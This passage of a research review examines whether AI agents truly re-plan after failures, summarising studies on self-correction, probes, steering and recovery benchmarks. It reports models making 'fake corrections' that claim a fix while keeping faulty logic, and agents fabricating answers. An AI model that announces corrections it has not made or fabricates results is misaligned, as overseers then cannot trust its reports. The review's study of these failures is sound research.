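The apparent author of a message can also change how a model treats it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about an arithmetic or logic problem and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also added an exact copy of the wrong step, labelled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems each, using only problems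 on which the model had failed to correct the step without being asked.

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to explicitly reject the wrong step, with significant increases ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of runs when the copy was a memory entry and in 3.3% when it was a tool result. Drawing attention to the step doesn't seem to explain the effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the step within Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning, the rejection rate rose by only 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

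The labels had little effect on the final answers, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. In any test that judges detection by what an agent writes, including *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an agent that silently works around a bad result would look as if it had missed the problem.

### Error messages when nothing failed

The remaining combination is an error message without a failure, which matters most for actions that change something, such as sending an email or making a payment. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't prove that such an action failed, because the tool may have completed it and lost only the reply. Since the model is instructed under their guidance to repeat a call after a transient error, they recommend limiting that guidance to calls that are safe to repeat, unless someone first checks what happened.

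*Outcome Monitors* provides some evidence on false alarms, because its program occasionally flagged good results. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, it issued 16 mistaken notices across 14 runs. Agents completed 74 tasks with the program and 74 without it. Five tasks succeeded only with the program and five only without it. Ordinary variation between runs could produce differences of this size, so the figures don't show whether agents checked the notices or ignored them.

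Chen and colleagues ran a related test on problems that the models had already solved correctly. They added a false claim labelled as a user message, tool result or memory entry, and the models adopted it in at most 3.3% of runs. When the false claim was in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the model adopted it in 83% of runs. When an instruction told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%. These claims were about arithmetic and logic, not error messages, but the results suggest that whether a model checks a false message depends heavily on the prompt.

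A more direct test would give an agent the same "timeout" message in two versions of the email task, one where the email has gone out and one where it hasn't. An agent that always resends fails the first version and one that always stops fails the second, but an agent that checks the sent folder can pass both.

Checking the sent folder could itself be a trained-in routine, since checking before repeating a payment or a message is standard advice to programmers. The experimenter could make the test harder by removing access to the folder and leaving a less obvious source of the same information, such as a delivery log that the agent can reach only by combining two other tools. The agent would then have to work out how to check before deciding whether to resend the email.

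## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activity

After a timeout from the email tool, an agent might write "Wait, the email may have gone out anyway" and then look for a delivery log. That sentence could mark the moment when the agent re-plans, or the agent could have learned to write such sentences without doing the thinking they describe. The training data of models that reason at length contains many passages in which "wait" comes just before a correction. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematics problems, where corrections are easy to check. A model that rethinks its algebra gets no new information from a tool, so most of these results apply to agents only indirectly.

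### Checking an error and explaining it

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the steps of written reasoning into 17 categories. Four are kinds of reflection: checking earlier work for errors, considering what would have happened under a different choice, identifying the cause of a success or failure, and adjusting the overall strategy. People labelled 9,841 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled another 267,693 using a prompt the researchers had refined to match the human labels.

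An agent often needs to identify the cause of a failure before it can make a new plan. But the models in this study, mainly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mostly checked their work. They seldom identified the cause of an error and usually just started another attempt. In one exception, a model calculated that a triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for part of it. The model traced the error to its coordinates, which it had taken from code that drew the diagram at a different scale. This identified what to change, and the model started over. The automatic labels agreed less well with the human ones in rare categories such as this, so the exact frequency of such diagnoses is uncertain.

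Checks made after an answer rarely improved it. R1 corrected only five answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. *First Try Matters* similarly found that most reflections leave the answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and prompted it for the fuller kinds of reflection, which produced 43 corrections (69%). The models could evidently have fixed many of these errors, although some of the gain may have come just from trying again. Unlike the older models, the newer MiniMax-M2 checked its work more in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, but it still rarely identified causes.

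### Saying the right thing and repeating the error

A model can also announce a correction without making one. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted a prompt into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal an error the model had made early on. Reasoning models often work out one solution and then try others, so the researchers could compare the responses at different stages.

During the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases it made what the researchers call a fake correction, editing the text superficially but keeping the same faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, so the model made real corrections less than 5% of the time. The errors all came from the first fifth of the reasoning, so later prompts were also further from the error, and distance may explain some of the decline.

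An agent that writes "I see the problem now" and then continues with its old plan has also made a fake correction. The actions that follow such a statement are therefore much better evidence of genuine re-planning than the statement itself.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7, a more open-ended task. The models had to come up with trick questions for a psychological test, each with an obvious but wrong answer, without reusing questions from existing versions of the test. When a question failed, the model tried again, either with no further help or after explaining the failure and writing advice for itself.

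Of 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same category as the first. Some categories were so common that random draws from the observed failures would have matched 74.7% of the time. The models therefore repeated the same category of failure about 11 percentage points more often than chance, which is much weaker evidence that they learned nothing from their failures than the 85.4% rate alone would be.

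The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1% after the second attempts, but a second attempt can only add successes. It is fairer to compare the success rates of first and second attempts, which we can work out from the reported averages. When the models had to invent questions, about 13% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, 44% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts. Something about the second attempt helped with finding questions, but it may not have been the reflection, because simply retrying did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

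A model may state a rule without the rule having much effect on what it does. In one transcript, o4-mini mentioned the rule against reusing test questions, wrongly claimed that a well-known riddle about lily pads was not in the test, and submitted it. On its second attempt, it justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again.

### The same error from a user or from the model

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error or because nothing prompts it to look. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui tested 14 models that do not reason at length and calculated each model's "blind spot":

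1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error and 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The models could correct many errors from the user that they left uncorrected in their own replies.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy without the word and 79.3% with it. With extended reasoning on, it reached 89.4%. "Wait" contains no information about what the error is, so the model must have worked out the correction from what it already knew.

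Phrases of this kind can therefore help, but the benchmark doesn't measure the harm they can do. Every example contains an error, so a model loses nothing by doubting everything it has written. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's later solutions to a problem replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and a wrong answer with a right one in only 1% to 7%. These figures exclude problems on which the first and later solutions were both right.

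The blind spot has at least three explanations. The first is that the models saw too few corrections in training. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often mark a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the test problems mostly were, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself.

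Another explanation is that models treat text differently depending on whose turn it appears in, which the relabelling experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* also support. A third is that a model tends to continue in line with what it has just written, whereas "Wait" often comes before a change of mind, both in human writing and in training examples.

These explanations are compatible, since training could have produced all three tendencies. Each explains only what starts a correction. A model could respond to "Wait" by habit and still work out the correction itself, just as an agent with a general habit of diagnosing failures can re-plan. Even strong evidence that the trigger is a routine is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the recovery is a routine.

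Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to correct. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, whatever the wording.

### Altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A more direct way to find out whether a reasoning step matters is to alter it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, told the model to give its answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The "true-thinking score" of a step is the average size of the two changes:

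score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

The second measurement is necessary because a correct check may seem useless when the steps before it are also correct. Suppose a model has calculated a rate of 0.88 pounds to the euro and then checks the multiplication. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check might lower the model's confidence in 0.88 only from 95% to 94%. If the earlier steps have been altered, altering the check might lower it from 50% to 20%. The score would be ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, mostly because the check helps when the earlier steps are wrong.

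Many steps had almost no effect. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed. Some of the steps with almost no effect were checks. The model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps before it.

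This method can't directly test a sentence like "Wait, that is wrong", which contains no numbers to alter. Such a sentence may also work by changing what the model writes next, but the method asks for an immediate answer, so the model never writes that text. A low score is therefore better evidence that the model didn't use a step's content than that the step was useless.

In a smaller experiment on ten problems, Chen and colleagues corrupted a step in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, they gave the step a low score, which they took as a sign that the step was redundant. But the model may have noticed the corruption and repaired it, so a low score could also be a sign of recovery.

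Among the agent experiments, the closest comparison is by Kaynar and colleagues, who stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. This hardly changed how often the agents recovered correctly, but it made them fabricate answers more often.

### Plans written before and after a failure

Some agents write a plan before they act, so researchers can compare the plan before and after a failure. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with 104 tasks on live websites. An agent based on GPT-5 nano listed its subgoals and tried to achieve each one through actions such as clicking and filling in forms. If several attempts at a subgoal failed, it could revise the list once. It wrote its plans either in English or in PDDL, a formal language for describing what each action requires and what it changes.

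A language model then compared the agent's plans with plans derived from human experts' notes on the same tasks.

| | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with a human counterpart | 70.6% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

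The revised plans were generally less like the human ones, but the agent completed more subgoals and tasks with them. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring a website first leads to plans the agent can carry out more easily. We would expect this from re-planning, because the human plans don't reflect what the agent learned from its failed attempt. The result shows that similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a recovery.

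Parts of the result have simpler explanations. The agent was prompted to list only the remaining steps if its old plan was still usable, so the comparison may have counted some completed steps as missing. An agent can also raise its subgoal completion rate by dividing the work into easier subgoals. Easier subgoals wouldn't explain the rise in completed tasks, but the extra attempts might. A useful control would give the agent the same number of extra attempts with its old plan.

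The prompt also stated that the previous plan had failed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent could have detected the failure itself. There is less doubt about whether the agent used the plan, because the software included the current subgoal in the prompt for each action. But the agent often failed to carry out even good plans. It succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks with human plans, so a failed task is weak evidence that the agent planned badly.

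### Reading a plan from a network's activity

An agent may also have a plan that it never writes down. As a neural network processes its input, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to predict something from these numbers. A researcher could record an agent's activations during thousands of games and train a probe to predict where the agent will be ten moves later. If the probe does well on new games, the activations contain information about the agent's future moves.

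The agent might not use that information. To find out, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations directly and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. If they replace the pattern for "go left around the wall" with the pattern for "go right", an agent that uses the pattern should go right.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers used probes to find concepts relevant to planning in the agent's activations, studied how plans formed there, and confirmed through interventions that the plans affected the agent's behaviour. The agent's planning process strongly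 resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra computation. This improvement should help distinguish a network that searches from one that outputs stored answers. Together with the results of the interventions, it is much stronger evidence of planning than success at the puzzle alone.

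Bush and colleagues show that a network can learn to plan through model-free training, which researchers usually associate with habits. The term "model-free" describes how an agent learned. Even if training rewarded successful actions and never taught the agent to plan, a developer therefore can't conclude that it has learned only routines.

These results are about plans in general. To test for re-planning in the same agent, researchers could move a box partway through a puzzle and check whether the plan in the agent's activations changed before its next move.

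### Directions that start a correction

In language models, researchers have found simpler internal patterns that affect whether a model corrects itself. They often describe such a pattern as a *direction*, a set of numbers they can add to or subtract from the model's activations. Changing a model's behaviour this way is called steering.

Tsui compared a model's activations at the end of an error in its own reply with its activations at the end of the same error in a user's message. The average difference gives a direction for whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's. Shifting activations towards the user-message pattern made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own replies, while random changes of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work largely through a different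 mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction from the difference between steps that affected the answer and steps that did not. Steering along this direction could make models use correct checks they had previously ignored, which fixed up to about 51% of the wrong answers that resulted from ignoring them. It could also make models follow altered steps they had previously ignored. In one Qwen model, this changed 55.0% of right answers to wrong ones, compared with 4.0% for a random direction.

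Steering in the opposite direction, to make models ignore a harmful step, gave less clear results. For a Nemotron model on one set of problems, it corrected 91.2% of wrong answers, but steering in a random direction corrected 76.5%, so most of the effect could have come from disturbing the step in almost any way.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a model without training in extended reasoning. Adding it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the model with such training, caused backtracking, but adding it to the original model did not. Training had apparently connected an existing pattern to a new behaviour. The researchers suspect that this is one of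 several directions that together control backtracking.

The experimenters could start backtracking by adding the direction, without waiting for the model to find an error. In this respect the direction resembles the trigger of a recovery routine. But because the direction only starts the process, it doesn't show whether the model then repeats a stored alternative or works out a new one.

### A plan that changes when the situation changes

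Good internal evidence for re-planning would include a plan in the agent's activations that changes after a perturbation and causes the agent's next actions. For the agent that converts euros to pounds, researchers could train a probe on ordinary tasks to predict the next few tool calls. They would then disable the direct rate tool and run the probe on the agent's activations after it receives the error but before its next call. If the agent has re-planned, the probe should predict a request for the euro-dollar rate, then one for the dollar-pound rate.

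The probe would have to predict more than what can be predicted from the agent's text. If the transcript says "I'll go through the dollar", a probe might just pick up those words. Researchers could check this by training a second probe on the text alone and seeing whether adding the activations improves the predictions. They could also look for the new plan in activations recorded before the agent writes about it.

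Next, the researchers would replace the dollar in the internal plan with the Swiss franc, assuming that a route through the franc also works. An agent that was following the plan should then request the euro-franc rate. If it still requested the euro-dollar rate, the probe had probably found information that the agent wasn't using.

The plan should also depend on the goal. If the user allows paid services in one copy of a run and forbids them in another, the same error message should lead a re-planner to form a different internal plan in each copy.

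An agent with a large store of ready-made plans could still pass all these tests. To rule this out, researchers would need signs that the agent was working out the plan, such as activations that represent several possible routes before the agent selects one. Giving the agent extra computation before its next call, or testing it on a failure based on an invented rule, would also help.

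## Recovery from naturally occurring mistakes

In the tests described so far, researchers usually choose the failure and its timing. Agents also make many mistakes on their own, and developers keep logs of them. These mistakes are more realistic than injected ones because they reflect the mix of errors that occurs in real use, and because the misunderstanding that led an agent into a mistake may also keep it from noticing. When an experimenter switches off a tool, the failure does not come from a misunderstanding by the agent.

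Researchers have less control over naturally occurring mistakes. An outsider who reads a log usually can't tell whether a fix was new to the agent, and the mistakes aren't assigned at random. Suppose two agents each fix 90% of easy mistakes and 20% of hard ones. The first agent makes ten of each kind and fixes 11 of the 20, or 55%. The second is careful enough to make only the ten hard ones and fixes two, or 20%. The second agent looks far worse at recovering, although the two are equally good at it. *CUA-Recovery* avoids this problem by starting different agents from the same inherited mistakes, which isn't possible with logs of ordinary use.

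### Errors in 1,259 recorded runs

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,259 runs in which agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5 used websites and office software. Two language models independently marked where each error began, where the agent first showed signs of noticing it, and where the agent resolved it. Three researchers then checked the labels. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and was back on the airline's site three steps after that.

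The agents recovered from 725 of their 1,403 errors (52%), typically within two or three steps. In 172 of these recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error. For instance, an agent might flip between two product pages without learning anything new, then pick the right product. A recovery like this needs neither a new plan nor a routine that responds to a sign of failure, because the agent carries on with its task.

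The researchers also looked at what happened after a recovery. They found 613 pairs of errors in which the agent resolved the first error before the second began.

| Later error | Pairs | Agent recovered from the later error | Later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from an error helps an agent with later errors of the same type, but that evidence that it helps with other types is limited. This fits an agent that repeats its earlier fix without working it out again, which it can do because the transcript already contains both the error and what resolved it. Repeating the fix would help if the agent clicked the wrong field again, but not if it then used a wrong file path.

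Re-planning could also produce this pattern. The agent may have worked out the first fix from scratch, and a sensible planner would reuse it. Whatever the agent learned about the application while re-planning would also help mainly with similar errors. The first recovery in each pair is therefore the informative one, but the comparison doesn't show how the agent found it.

The first recovery may not have helped at all. The study doesn't include later errors that followed an *unresolved* error for comparison, and some types of error are easier to fix than others. Suppose agents learn nothing during a run, and they fix 85% of errors of some types and 15% of errors of other, equally common types. If an agent has just fixed an error, it was probably one of the easy types. The agent's chance of fixing another error of the same type is then (0.85² + 0.15²) / (0.85 + 0.15), or about 75%, while its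 chance with an unrelated type stays at 50%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the real ones without any learning. The speed figures have a similar weakness, because ties count as "no more steps", and two errors that need the same two-step fix will tie.

Agents also finished the task more often when they recovered from every error. They completed 60.0% of those runs, compared with 20.6% of runs in which they recovered from no errors and 18.0% of runs in which they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was therefore associated with no more success than no recovery. But the groups differ in other ways. The partial-recovery group includes only runs with at least two errors, and those runs may also have had harder tasks.

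The direction of cause is also doubtful. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* covers about 4,000 errors by coding agents. Successful runs had 2.09 errors per task and failed runs had 2.71. In successful runs, the agents recovered from 95.0% of their errors. Snorkel AI concludes that the ability to recover is what separates success from failure. But a run is unlikely to succeed if a serious error remains, so a high recovery rate among successful runs is almost guaranteed, whatever produced the recoveries.

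### Repairing a step or going around it

Most of these studies count both repaired steps and new routes as recoveries, although a new route is much better evidence of re-planning. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) separate the two. They analysed runs in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots by writing numerical commands, such as a gripper position, without task-specific training. The model had to state what each action was meant to achieve, so the researchers could judge each action separately.

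Of 12,163 failed actions, the agent later repaired 6,435 (53%) directly, for example by grasping again after a miss. It got around another 589 (5%) by a different route and never recovered from the remaining 5,139 (42%). In one of the 589, the agent had failed to pick up a ball lying inside a cup. It pursued the same goal with a different step, picking up the cup with the ball still in it, ready to pour the ball out. But lifting a container to get at its contents is common knowledge, so the agent may have learned the idea in pretraining rather than worked it out during the task.

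New routes made up about 8% of the recoveries. At least nine in ten recoveries were of a kind that a "try that step again" routine could also produce. The 8% isn't an estimate of how often the agent re-planned, since a second grasp is often the right choice for a planner too. The count also slightly overstates the share of retries, because one successful grasp counts as a recovery from every miss before it.

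Recovery also depended on what had gone wrong. The agent eventually recovered from 63.7% of failed grasps, but from only 35.7% of the failures in which a held object missed its target, such as a plug that ended up beside its socket. Allowing more actions didn't close the gap. An agent that only retries would show this pattern, since another attempt is no more precise than the last. A good planner with an imprecise arm would show it too, if every route to the goal required the same precision.

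GPT-6 Astra also labelled the failures. In a sample of 400 actions, its labels matched human annotators' initial labels for 79% of the outcomes and, among the failures, 81% of the causes. When the annotators reviewed the disagreements, they mostly accepted the model's labels. Even so, a modest number of wrong labels could noticeably change the size of a category as small as 5%.

### Going back on request

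An agent can also recover by undoing its mistake and continuing from where it was. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this on a computer. The errors in the test are only partly natural, because a copy of the agent was told to make them.

The researchers start from a run in which the agent completed a task. They repeat its actions three times and keep the run only if all three repeats succeed, so that any later failure is unlikely to be bad luck. They then replay the run up to an intermediate point, which becomes the target. From that point, a copy of the same model, told to go badly off track, takes one or more wrong actions. The agent under test then gets a limited number of steps to recover.

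The researchers score the result using *goal-oriented action replay*, carrying out the remaining actions of the original run from wherever the agent ended up. The recovery counts if these actions complete the task and the agent's final screen matches the target. The replay matters because two screens can look identical even if a hidden file has changed.

In *implicit* recovery, the agent continues with its ordinary instructions. In *explicit* recovery, it learns that an error has occurred, receives a picture of the target state and has to return to that state. The success rate was on average 17.86 percentage points higher for explicit recovery. The three general models gained more than the two agents with extensive further training on computer tasks. The table shows implicit recovery under two step limits and the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed with and without an added recovery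 procedure.

| Model | Implicit, up to 2 steps | Implicit, up to 10 steps | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, with recovery procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B (general) | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (specialised) | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
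| EvoCUA-32B (specialised) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Bang and colleagues interpret the gap between implicit and explicit recovery as a sign that the ability to recover is latent, so agents have it but seldom use it. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the implicit score can count a good recovery as a failure. If an agent undoes the mistake in one step and uses the other nine to continue the task, its screen no longer matches the target and the run counts as a failure. A run also counts as a failure if the agent leaves the mistake alone and finds another way to finish. This scoring probably explains much of Claude's fall from 27.0% to 6.4% when it had more steps.

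In the explicit condition, the agent is also told that something went wrong and given a picture of where to go, so it only has to work out how to get there. Success shows that the agent can carry out a return that it often didn't make unasked, but not that it has a latent ability to notice a mistake or choose a new course. A useful control would be to tell the agent that something had gone wrong without giving it the picture.

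The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken recovery. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size, developer and original training, and each faced tests built from its own successful runs. The specialised agents also differ from each other. With explicit instructions and across various settings, UI-TARS returned to the target in 27% to 32% of the one-step tests on Linux, while EvoCUA did so in at most 4% on Linux and 14% to 20% on Windows. Comparing a specialised agent with the model it was built from would be a cleaner test of this explanation.

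The effect on ordinary tasks was small. Each figure in the last two columns comes from only two runs of the benchmark, and most of the differences are within the spread between runs.

### Starting from another model's failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test that uses a weaker model's real failures. GPT-4o mini attempted command-line tasks, and the researchers kept the runs that failed. Stronger models then took over from the files and settings GPT-4o mini had left behind.

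In tests reported in *Recovery-Bench*, five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks from a fresh start, but only 11.2% when they took over a failed run. The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place, with 34.8%, to third, while GPT-5 rose to first despite completing only 20.2% of tasks from a fresh start. *Recovery-Bench* therefore treats resilience to earlier errors as a separate measure of performance.

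All five models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The change in ranking is still a good reason not to infer recovery ability from general ability, but it is much weaker evidence about how GPT-5 recovered. GPT-5 could have ranked first because it had a better set of repair routines or because it re-planned better, or something about the fresh-start test may have lowered its ranking there. An agent can also pass by ignoring the earlier attempt and starting over, if the damage allows it.

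In the same test, models did worse when they received a summary of the failed actions along with the damaged environment than when they received the environment alone, and worst when they received the full history. A history of failed attempts is useful to a planner because it rules out routes that don't work. A model that tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text would instead repeat the same mistakes, as the very small models in Gumaan's experiments did. However, a real planner might also lose track in a long and misleading transcript, so the result is evidence against effective re-planning in these models but doesn't rule it out.

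### Using a fact from earlier in the same run

Some events in ordinary logs would be stronger evidence than any of these rates. Suppose the agent that converts euros to pounds is looking up its colleague's address and comes across a message about holiday dates, which also mentions that the finance team posts the day's exchange rates in a shared folder. Twenty steps later, the rate tool permanently stops working. The agent goes straight to the folder, finds the rate and finishes the task.

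No training example can contain this workaround, because the folder belongs to this run. The error message doesn't point to the workaround either. The agent had to connect something it had read for another purpose with what it now needed. A habit of searching all available files after a failure could also find the rate, but the agent opened the right folder first, which is evidence against that explanation. This was also the first time it used the workaround, so it couldn't have copied the fix from its own transcript.

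Other behaviour would suggest a trained-in routine, such as when an agent responds to an error message in the same way even in tasks where that response can't help, or retries a tool after reading that it is permanently gone. One such case could be an oversight, but a consistent pattern across many runs would be hard to explain as re-planning.

Anyone who searches a large collection of logs for clever workarounds will find some by chance. If one routine recovery in a thousand looked like a clever use of an earlier fact, the 7,024 robot recoveries in *AgentRoboCritic* would contain about seven such cases. Researchers should decide what counts before they search, and report how many recoveries they examined.

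If they have saved the state of the run, they can also test a promising case by restarting it many times from just before the agent read the message, leaving the mention of the folder in some copies and removing it from others. If the agent opened the folder first in 18 of 20 copies with the mention and 2 of 20 without it, the mention almost certainly guided its choice. In a third set of copies, the message could add that the finance team stopped updating the folder last year. An agent that merely returns to any source it has seen mentioned would still take the old rate, while one that is working out what will reach the goal should look elsewhere.
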